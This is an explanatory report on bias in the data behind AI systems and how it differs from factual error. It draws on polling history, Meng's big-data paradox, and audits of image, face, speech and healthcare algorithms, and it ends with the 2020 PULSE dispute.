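# Bias in the data that AI systems learn from and search, and how it differs from factual error

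## What data bias is, and how it differs from factual error

Data bias is a mismatch between the data behind an AI system and the people, languages and situations the system serves. This mismatch skews the system's answers in a consistent direction. A model that learned to detect heart attacks mostly from men's records is likely to miss more of them in women. A chatbot that learned mostly from American web pages may illustrate every answer about farming with farms in Iowa. Those answers can be biased as a group even if each statement about Iowa is true, whereas a factual error is a fault in a single statement.

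The AI systems behind today's chatbots use data in four places. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text by training on a vast collection, much of it from the web. In tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples and on judgements by people or other models about which answers are better. Developers then use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to score and compare systems. Many systems also fetch documents when a user asks a question and answer from those, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Skewed pretraining or tuning data changes the model itself. A skewed benchmark hides a model's gaps from the people testing it without changing the model. Skewed search results can bias a model's answers even when its training was sound.

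### A lean without a culprit

In statistics, bias is the difference between what a procedure yields on average and the true value. The term does not imply blame, unlike the everyday word, which means prejudice.

bias = (average result over many repetitions) − (true value)

Random error is the scatter of single results around their average. Suppose one bathroom scale reads exactly 2 kg too heavy every time, while a second is right on average but its readings have a standard deviation of 2 kg. For a single weighing they are equally bad, because the expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, which is 4 for both. After a hundred weighings, the second scale's average is typically off by about 0.2 kg, while the first scale's is still off by 2 kg. More data of the same kind does not reduce bias, which is why an American election poll in 1936 could be huge and still badly wrong.

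A procedure can be biased in this sense without anyone intending harm. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) write that statistical biases "can occur in the absence of prejudice, partiality, or discriminatory intent". Their two other categories are systemic bias, in which an institution's ordinary rules favour some groups, and human bias, which is systematic error in people's thinking. Each kind can contribute to the others. For example, an employer's past habits end up in its hiring records, and a model trained on those records learns the habits with no prejudice of its own.

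In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Danks and London (2017) define bias broadly, as deviation from a statistical, moral or legal standard. By their figures, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both shares differ from women's share of the population, so both professions are statistically biased relative to it. Whether either is morally biased depends on a moral standard and on facts about how people enter those jobs, not on the percentages alone.

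A claim of bias is incomplete unless it states a reference, the standard used to judge a set of answers skewed. The reference could be census shares or the views of a system's own users. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) argues that bias is not an objective property of a system and has meaning only relative to goals or references. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in language models, defines a model as biased if, for some set of inputs, the distribution of its answers differs from the reference distribution and the difference recurs when the test is repeated. This definition doesn't specify who picks the reference, which is the subject of much of the disagreement about bias in AI.

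### Two checks

A factual error is a false statement. Each statement can be checked on its own, and software can do much of the checking. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes the usual method for long answers, which is to break an answer into single claims and verify each against documents from the web. The answer's precision is the share of its claims that pass this check.

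Precision doesn't measure omissions, a limitation that *Beyond Precision* (2026) aims to address. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) offers one remedy, which is to measure what share of the relevant facts in a background collection of texts an answer includes. Suppose the collection holds 20 relevant facts and an answer states 8 of them correctly and nothing else. Its precision is 100%, but its coverage is only 40%. The answer is merely short if the 12 missing facts are spread across all sides of the question, but skewed if they all favour the same side. Neither score distinguishes these cases unless someone has first sorted the facts by side.

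Checking for a skew means comparing many answers, or what an answer leaves out, with a stated reference. A reference is needed because every answer has to omit something. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) examined whether chatbots leave religion out of everyday ethical advice. No fact determines how often advice on grief should mention prayer, so they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,125 Americans whether they would expect a religious element in answers to various questions, then compared the models' answers with those expectations. This comparison measures representation, not correctness. The same survey in a much less religious country would presumably have produced a different reference, and perhaps a different verdict on the same answers.

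Three imaginary assistants show how the two checks can give different results. Each answers 1,000 questions, 900 from people in group A and 100 from people in group B.

| Assistant | Wrong for group A (900 questions) | Wrong for group B (100 questions) | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 90 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Lopsided | 45 (5%) | 55 (55%) | 100 (10%) |
| One-region | 0 | 0 | 0 |

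On a leaderboard that reports only the overall score, the even and the lopsided assistant tie, but the lopsided one is wrong more often than right for someone in group B. The average doesn't show this because only a tenth of the questions come from group B: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. Bad luck can't explain the pattern, because if 100 errors fell at random over the 1,000 questions, group B would get about 10 of them, give or take 3, and it got 55. The first check will catch each of the lopsided assistant's wrong answers as a factual error, but the skew appears only when someone splits the results by group and compares them with equal error rates.

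An AI assistant asked for examples of great bridges, successful school reforms or traditional breakfasts might give only examples that are real and accurately described, but all from the same part of the world. A fact-checker would find no errors, but the examples would be heavily skewed relative to a reference such as where the assistant's users live. If the users had asked only about that region, the same answers would not be skewed.

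Researchers have several names for what the one-region assistant does. Wingate and colleagues use *omissive bias* for regularly failing to mention a perspective or group that is relevant to the question. *Informational bias*, a term from the study of news media, is slant created by which true facts a writer includes, stresses or leaves out. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) notes that detecting this slant means comparing alternative selections of facts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists specific techniques, including cherry-picking, where an answer presents only the evidence for one narrative, and "nut-picking", where it presents a group's most extreme members as typical. Experiments since 2024 have tested how often real systems give such answers.

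### Seven places where harm can start

Developers who know that a system is skewed may still not know why. The most useful guide to the possible causes is *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), which identifies seven sources of harm, from data collection through to the system's use.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
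|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data match the world, and the world itself is the problem | A model learns from ordinary text to associate "nurse" with women |
| Representation bias | The data contain too little about part of the population | Records of an infection cover only people ill enough for screening |
| Measurement bias | What the data record is a poor stand-in for the real quantity | Arrests stand in for crime, though police watch some communities more closely |
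| Aggregation bias | One model treats unlike groups as if they were alike | A general language tool takes a local rapper's lyrics in Chicago teenagers' tweets for aggression |
| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens the gaps between groups | Compressing a model costs it the most accuracy on rare kinds of case |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not match the people who will use the system | A face benchmark has few dark-skinned women, so failures on them barely lower the score |
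| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its intended job | Judges use a forecast of reoffending to decide the length of a sentence |

Only the first three concern the data that a model learns from. Evaluation bias concerns the data used to test it, and the other three arise in how the model is built or used. Suresh and Guttag therefore object to blaming every bad outcome on "biased data".

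The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. In Suresh and Guttag's example, a medical researcher finds that a model misses heart attacks in women, and improves it by adding more records of women who had them. A colleague whose model rates women as weaker job candidates also adds more data on women, but the model doesn't improve. More data helped the first model because the fault was in its sampling, which included too few women with heart attacks. The fault in the hiring model was in its labels, which were ratings that people gave to candidates. If those ratings are biased against women, collecting more of them will add more biased labels.

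Historical bias fits awkwardly on the list because the data are accurate. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the classification, uses image search as its example. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. If 5% of the pictures for "CEO" show women, the results match the actual share. Google had by then changed its results to show a higher proportion of women, which departs from the actual share but may come closer to what people think such a page should convey. Which set of results is skewed depends on the reference used for comparison, and fact-checking cannot determine which reference to use.

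The seven sources also overlap. The lopsided assistant's 55 errors could come from a shortage of text about group B, careless labels for that group's questions, or a single model that applies group A's patterns to everyone, and the table of errors looks the same in each case. The scheme also lacks a separate stage that this report needs, for documents that a system fetches while answering. A skew in those documents resembles representation bias, but it arises after training and can differ from one question to the next.

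### Representative for what?

Representation bias, in the sense most relevant here, is a mismatch between the make-up of a dataset and its target population, meaning the people, languages and situations the system has to serve. A dataset can therefore be representative only of a particular target population. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The data may be free of statistical bias as a record of driving in Pittsburgh, but they are badly biased if the car is to drive throughout the United States, since it may have learned local customs as if they were general rules. A dataset can also become unrepresentative as its target population changes. Suresh and Guttag remark that data representative of Boston 30 years ago will probably not fit Boston today.

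Even once the population is settled, "representative" has more than one meaning. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found no generally accepted definition and pointed out a conflict between two common ones. A miniature keeps the proportions of the population, while coverage requires only that every relevant group be present. For the population of the three assistants, a miniature of 1,000 records has 900 from group A and 100 from group B, but a developer who wants coverage might take 500 from each. The miniature gives a better estimate of the system's average performance, though the balanced set gives a model five times as many records from group B to learn from. Suresh and Guttag describe a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. Even a sample with exactly the right proportions leaves the model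 less reliable for pregnant people, and Suresh and Guttag count this as representation bias.

The way people use a system can also change. Suppose the lopsided assistant becomes popular with group B, until half its questions come from that group. Its overall error rate rises from 10% to 30%, even though the model hasn't changed. The old test set no longer represents the questions the assistant gets, so it now understates the error rate.

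No dataset, however large, can match the population in every respect and so serve any purpose. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call such a match the universal representativeness ideal and explain that it is impossible because it would have to hold for combinations of characteristics as well as for each one separately. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics make 1,048,576 combinations, so a sample of a million people could not include them all. Someone has to choose which characteristics to match, and a poor choice can go unnoticed. Chasalow and Levy cite *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, which was meant to cover a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life" but left the answers of Black residents out of its results.

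Sometimes developers deliberately use data that don't match the world. Danks and London describe an algorithm that allocates healthcare and so will shape the future population. Its developers might train it on data that reflect the distribution they think is right, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. That choice is defensible if they disclose it, but presenting the data as an accurate description of the world would be misleading.

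Representativeness is hardest to show for a general-purpose chatbot. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) takes the population, for machine learning, to be all possible observations in the field of application, and adds that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents that population without knowing how it is distributed. For a heart-attack model at one hospital, patient records give a fair idea of that distribution. For a chatbot, the population is every question anyone might ask it, in any language, and no record covers them all. Developers can still compare their data with a chosen reference, such as the number of speakers of each language or the questions users asked last month, but they cannot prove that the data are simply "representative".

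## Opinion polls since 1936: why a huge sample can be wrong

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, posted about 10 million mock ballots to ask people how they would vote in that year's presidential election. Most of the addresses came from telephone directories and car registers. Nearly 2.4 million people returned their ballots, with 54% choosing the Republican challenger, Alf Landon, and 41% choosing President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won the election with 60.8% of the vote, and Landon took 8 of the 531 electoral votes.

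The poll could have been wrong even if every respondent answered truthfully, because the error lay in which voters were in the sample. All 1,293,669 people who chose Landon on the card may well have gone on to vote for him.

The magazine's final report, which the website History Matters reprints, described the figures as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". The editors had some warning from 1932, when their ballots favoured the Republicans in Massachusetts and Rhode Island. The editors suspected that too few Democrats had replied, and correctly predicted that Roosevelt would carry both states. In 1936 they again thought the Republican share there looked too high, but they still counted both states for Landon.

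The poll had already overstated the Republican share in every state in 1928, according to Chance, Kerr and Palmer in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*. It put Herbert Hoover, the Republican, at 63.3%, but he got 58.2%. Because Hoover won, the forecast still counted as a success. A poll that leans towards the eventual winner will name the right winner, so the magazine's run of correct forecasts was weak evidence that its method was sound.

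George Gallup, then new to polling, predicted from a sample of about 50,000 that Roosevelt would win. DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election* adds that he also predicted the *Digest*'s result, using a sample of only 3,000 people. He expected Roosevelt to get 44% of the magazine's ballots, and Roosevelt got 43%, not counting votes for minor candidates. Gallup could hardly have predicted the magazine's error if it had been due to chance.

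### Who got a ballot, and who sent it back

The usual explanation is that people with cars and telephones were well off during the Depression, and so voted Republican. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, argues that this account is mostly wrong and traces it to Gallup and the other new pollsters, who had a stake in showing that the old methods were unsound.

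The evidence is a Gallup poll from May 1937, in which interviewers asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. Lusinchi adjusted the answers to match known totals. Of those who owned a car, a telephone or both, 53.9% had voted for Roosevelt. Among everyone who received a ballot, Roosevelt led Landon by 56.6% to 43.4%, so the magazine would have named the right winner if all of them had replied. But nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. Of the poll's error of 19.6 points (again leaving out minor candidates), Lusinchi attributes 5.9 to the mailing list and 13.7 to who replied.

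That split is unreliable. The interviewers chose their own subjects within quotas, and 64% of the people who remembered getting a ballot said they had returned it, when the true figure was 24%. Lusinchi also had no independent data on how the non-repliers voted, and had to use the correction worked out for the repliers. The political scientist Peverill Squire had earlier used the same poll to reach nearly the opposite split, attributing 11 points to the list and 7 to the replies.

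Still, both estimates attribute much of the error to non-response, and the results from Chicago, Scranton and Allentown offer some support for this. In those cities the magazine sent ballots to between a third and all of the registered voters, and its editors said it got the same result as in the country as a whole. Lists of car owners can't explain the result in those cities, but non-response could, since only one in five people in Chicago replied.

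### An exact formula for the error

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived a formula that covers both causes, since it depends only on who ended up in the data, not on how they got there. In a population of N people, each person has a value X, which is 1 for a Roosevelt voter and 0 for anyone else, and a marker R, which is 1 if the poll recorded that person and 0 if it didn't. The average of X over the whole population is Roosevelt's true share, and the average of R is f, the share of the population recorded.

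The poll's result is the average of X among the people recorded. Since R × X is zero for everyone else, this equals the population average of R × X divided by f. Subtracting the true share gives the error:

error = average(R × X) / f − average(X)

error = [average(R × X) − f × average(X)] / f

The part in square brackets is the covariance of R and X, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no marker like R is √(f(1−f)). With σ for the standard deviation of X, the error becomes:

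error = ρ × √(f(1−f)) × σ / f

error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

We can check this with ten voters. Suppose five support Roosevelt, and a poll records three of them and one of the other five. The poll's estimate is 75%, the true share is 50%, and the error is 0.25. Here f is 0.4, σ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.408, and 0.408 × √(0.6/0.4) × 0.5 is also 0.25.

Meng calls ρ, the correlation between a value and whether it was recorded, the data defect correlation. If Roosevelt's supporters are less likely to reply than other people, ρ is negative and the poll underestimates his support. The formula's other two factors are the amount of data and how much people's answers vary. The formula follows from algebra alone and does not assume random sampling, but it does require the recorded answers to be true.

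For the *Digest*, the error was 0.41 − 0.608 = −0.198. The electorate was 45.6 million, so f was about 0.052 and √((1−f)/f) about 4.27. For a share of 60.8%, σ is √(0.608 × 0.392), or 0.488. Therefore:

ρ = −0.198 / (4.27 × 0.488) ≈ −0.095

A random sample of m voters has an expected squared error of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the *Digest*'s squared error gives m = 0.238/0.039, which is about 6. The *Digest*'s 2.4 million ballots estimated Roosevelt's share about as accurately as a random sample of six voters would on average.

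A correlation ρ of about −0.1 would be weak in most research, but it is very large for a poll. Random sampling keeps ρ down to roughly 1/√N, which is 0.00015 for 45.6 million voters. The poll's error equals ρ × √(N−1) times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. The same small tendency not to reply therefore increases the error more, relative to that of a random sample, in a large country than in a small one.

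### Small correlations and very large surveys

Meng's own example is the 2016 election. He compared the actual results in each state with the choices reported by 35,829 confirmed voters in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey. The correlations centred on zero for Hillary Clinton's supporters and on about −0.005 for Donald Trump's.

Suppose all the polls of that campaign combined had reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. (This is Meng's rough guess at an upper limit, not an actual dataset.) In a tied race, a correlation of −0.005 would mean that 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. That difference of a tenth of a percentage point would make the polls underestimate Trump's share by 2.5 points, the typical error of a random sample of 400. Someone who trusted the sample size would have reported a margin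 of error of 0.06 points.

Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Adding more responses of the same kind narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. A large dataset can still be more accurate than a small survey. Meng compares records covering 80% of a population with a survey sent to 1% of it, which 60% of those people answered. The records give the better average unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If they cover only half the population, the threshold falls to about 13 times. The records' advantage depends on the share of the population they cover, and very few large datasets cover anywhere near 80%.

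Survey estimates of COVID-19 vaccination could be checked unusually well because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys with that count in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021).

| Survey | Typical responses | Overestimate of adults with a first dose, mid-May 2021 |
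|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021 the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses estimated vaccination about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would. The CDC's count also has errors, but even if it was off by 5% in either direction, the survey's estimate was still 14 to 20 percentage points too high. The survey's organisers had said it was meant for comparing places and times, and had advised caution with single estimates. But the comparisons were flawed too, since both large surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising, and their rankings of the states in March agreed poorly with the CDC's.

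*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated first doses by 37% on average, and one with about 2,700 overestimated them by 14%. But small surveys can be wrong too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys in the United States, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure.

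### What reweighting can repair

The standard remedy for a skewed sample is reweighting, which means counting under-represented records more heavily so that the sample matches the target population:

weight of a group = (its share of the population) / (its share of the sample)

The *Digest* could have done this, because its ballots also asked how people had voted in 1932. Among those who said they had voted, 50.7% reported choosing the Republican, but his actual share was 39.65%. Each of these people should therefore count as 0.782 of a voter, and each person who reported voting Democratic as 1.197. The statisticians Lohr and Brick proposed this adjustment, and Chance and colleagues reworked it state by state. It gives Roosevelt 26 of the 48 states and 276 electoral votes, enough to win, but the national vote comes out about level, some ten points below his real share.

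Reweighting fully removes bias only under two conditions. The first is that every group appears in the sample. A group with no responses has nothing to reweight, and a group with very few gets extreme weights. If a tenth of the population supplies 5 of 10,000 responses, each of the five counts 200 times, so five people determine a tenth of the result.

The other condition is that, within each group, the people recorded must resemble the people missing. This is much harder to meet and usually impossible to check from the sample itself. The *Digest* poll probably failed to meet it, however people are grouped. In Lusinchi's figures, 34.5% of Landon's supporters who owned both a car and a telephone returned their ballots, against 16.9% of Roosevelt's. Among professionals the rates were 42.8% and 16.2%, though these come from only 77 people. Weighting by wealth or occupation would have corrected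 the number of professionals in the sample, but too many of them would still have been Republicans.

The vaccine surveys had the same problem. The Facebook survey's weights ignored education and race, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political party and rural residence explain some of the error, since both are related to vaccination and neither survey weighted by them. They also reweighted one wave of Axios–Ipsos using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period. Careful recruitment, which for Axios–Ipsos included giving tablets and internet access to people who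 had none, seems to have reduced the error more than weighting did.

The ideal weight for a record is 1 divided by its probability of being recorded, which would bring the data defect correlation to zero on average. Meng points out that nobody knows these probabilities for most large datasets, and that a slight error in a very small probability produces a huge weight. Uneven weights also add random error. The weights in Household Pulse multiplied the variance of its estimates more than fourfold.

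### From averages to trained models

Meng's formula applies to averages. Meng left predictions about individuals to a later paper, and said that defining the data defect for most other quantities, such as a population's maximum, was an open problem.

The formula applies directly to a model's test score, because accuracy is an average. Let X be 1 when the model answers a question correctly and R be 1 when that question is in the test. If easy questions are more likely to get into the test, the score will be too high, however long the test is.

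It applies much less well to what a model learns. A poll yields one number, but a model can respond differently to different inputs. Suppose 90% of the records come from group A and 10% from group B, and the two groups need different answers. If the input reveals the group, and there are enough records from group B to learn from, a model can be right about both. If the input doesn't reveal the group, a model that always picks the most likely answer will give A's answer every time, which is a stronger skew than the 90:10 split in the data. So a model can be either less or more skewed than its dataset. Even f is hard to define for a web dataset of trillions of words, since nobody has a list of all the text the dataset is supposed to represent.

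Reweighting doesn't carry over cleanly to neural networks either. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, gave some training examples more weight than others. This changed the networks early in training, but the effect faded as training went on if the network could classify all its training examples correctly. Roughly, a network that gets every example right has little error left to correct, even if some examples count more heavily. Two common training techniques, L2 regularisation and batch normalisation, restored part of the effect, but without a principled way to set its size. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), got results consistent with these on artificial data and small images.

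*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) argues that the failure comes from the usual loss functions, the formulas that score a model's mistakes during training, and not from the size of the network. Under these functions, the penalty shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident in a right answer. Loss functions whose penalty shrinks more slowly made importance weighting effective again, in theory for simple models and in experiments with neural networks.

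These results are all about classifiers that can fit their training data perfectly. A language model generally can't do that in pretraining, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents. Weights may well keep more of their effect in pretraining as a result.

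## Image, speech and medical data since 1996: finding who was missing

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Friedman and Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Unlike the statistical definition, this one excludes consistent differences that are fair. They divided bias by origin into preexisting bias, which comes from society or a designer's attitudes; technical bias, which comes from the limits of the machinery; and emergent bias, which appears after release when the users or their needs change. Many of the systems they discussed, such as airline booking systems that listed some carriers' flights first, followed rules that people had written. When a system learns from data instead, bias can also come from that data.

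*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) compared 12 collections of pictures that researchers used for object recognition, most of which were meant to be as varied as possible. If each collection were a fair sample of the visual world, nobody could tell which one a picture came from. But a simple classifier trained on 1,000 pictures from each collection identified the right one for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing. This was partly because the collections had different purposes, with some focused on city streets and others on single objects. Even on cropped pictures of cars from five collections, though, the classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

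These quirks affected how well models worked on other collections. Classifiers trained to recognize cars scored an average of 53.4 out of 100 on test pictures from the collection they were trained on, and 27.5 on pictures from the other collections. But classifiers trained to recognize people using ImageNet, one of the largest collections, had a higher average score on the other collections than on ImageNet itself, because some of the others were easier.

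Much larger collections still have these signatures. Liu and He (2025), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three large modern datasets, and a modern neural network identified which one an image came from 84.7% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The test shows that datasets differ, but not which is closest to the world or who is missing from them. Torralba and Efros pointed out that measuring how well a dataset represents the visual world would take a reference dataset of that whole world, which could have biases of its own.

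### Where the pictures came from

One way to find who is missing from an image dataset is to compare where its pictures come from with where people live. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, worked out the country of origin for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, a dataset that Google released in 2016. More than 32% came from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. China and India, the world's two most populous countries, supplied 1% and 2%. In ImageNet, where they could locate a smaller part of the pictures, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. The pictures they could locate may not be typical of the rest, but that is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

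They then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms and other subjects from their own communities. Models trained on either dataset recognised these bridegrooms much less reliably than those in the standard test pictures, and the ImageNet model often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour. Shankar and colleagues found that the faces in the pictures had influenced the wrong answers most, although unfamiliar clothing would be the more obvious explanation. The test may have understated the problem, because the people in Hyderabad used web search, which itself relies partly on image classifiers.

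In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial, on photographs of 117 kinds of household item. Instead of finding images through web search, they used Dollar Street, a set of photographs taken in 264 homes in 54 countries, with each household's income recorded. They counted a system as correct if a human judge accepted any of its top five guesses. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia or Burkina Faso than in the United States. All five commercial systems misidentified a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as food.

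DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes in the training data. First, ImageNet and similar collections have few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Second, collectors usually started from a list of English words and searched for pictures tagged with them, which misses pictures tagged in other languages. Searching the photo site Flickr for the same thing in Hindi and in English returned visibly different pictures.

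Some of the gap may come from the test's labels instead. In Dollar Street, the label "refrigerator" can refer to a pot that a poor household uses to keep food cool. A system that calls it a pot is correct but may be marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) addresses this by giving each photograph two labels, one for the object's function and one for its ordinary name. It relabels a straw mat filed under "bed" as a straw mat used for sleeping.

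### Faces and voices

The best-known audit of this period is about faces. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets had few dark-skinned women, who made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse. So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which they divided into lighter and darker halves. The products gave these error rates in spring 2017:

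| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The pattern appears only when skin type and gender are considered together. Face++, a Chinese product, was most accurate on darker men and least accurate on darker women. A less balanced test would have hidden much of the difference between groups. For example, if Microsoft's error rates for the four groups stayed the same, its overall error on IJB-A's mix of people would be only 2.2%.

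Most of the darker faces came from African parliaments and most of the lighter ones from European parliaments, whose photographs were often sharper. To check whether picture quality explained the results, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and a fifth of the members had lighter skin. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else. This makes picture quality an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that the training data caused the errors, and none of the companies said what data they had used. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

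Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, came closer to finding a cause. They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, matching the recordings by the speaker's age and gender and by length. They measured the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words dropped + words added) / (words spoken)

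If someone says ten words and the transcript replaces two, drops one and adds one, the word error rate is 0.4. The average rate across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The gap was much wider for the worst transcripts. If transcripts with a rate above 0.5 are counted as unusable, 23% of Black speakers' recordings produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of white speakers'.

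Speech recognition usually combines a language model, which predicts likely words, with an acoustic model, which interprets sounds. Koenecke and colleagues couldn't inspect the commercial language models, so they tested three public ones. These gave lower probabilities to some grammar of African American Vernacular English, such as "he a pastor", but overall they predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers'. The researchers then compared 206 pairs of short phrases in which a Black and a white speaker had said the same words. The error rates still averaged about 0.19 for the Black speakers and 0.10 for the white speakers, so the difference has to come from the sound.

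"Racial disparities in automated speech recognition" (2020) calls too little training audio from Black speakers the "likely" cause of their higher error rates, but the study didn't test this by retraining a system. The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents could explain part of the gap. However, errors rose with the number of African American English features in a recording. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used the fewest of these features, the error rate was close to that of the white Californians.

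All these figures describe old products. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the face test in August 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. IBM left the general face recognition market in 2020, and Microsoft began withdrawing gender classification in 2022. The speech and household figures date from 2019 or earlier, so they don't show error rates in 2026.

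Large gaps persist in some systems now in use. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of software that police use to search a national database of photographs. At one of the less strict settings, the share of searches that wrongly returned a match was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women it was 9.9%. Searching for a match is a different task from labelling gender, so these figures can't show whether the gaps of 2017 have grown or shrunk.

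### Patients who were present, with the wrong label

A group can be well represented in the data and still get worse results. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that American health systems used to find patients for a programme of extra care. They had records and the software's risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

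The software had learned to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as transport and jobs, and to patients' dealings with doctors. The cost forecasts were therefore accurate, but as a measure of need they underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though race was not an input.

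Data from more patients of the same kind would not have reduced the bias, because a model trained on more records predicts cost more precisely and so reproduces the gap between cost and need more precisely. The manufacturer found the same bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients.

Changing the label did help. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, varying only what each model predicted, and compared which patients each one ranked in the top 3%.

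| The model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at identifying what it had been trained to predict, so the choice of model depends on what the programme is for. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers then tried a label that combined health and cost. Among the 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, and the new label cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers also estimated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of patients who qualify automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that figure comes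 from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones, and no working model achieved it.

### The 2020 dispute over data and models

In June 2020, PULSE, a research program that makes sharp photographs of faces from blurred ones, turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that PULSE relied on a network trained mainly on pictures of white people, and predicted that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

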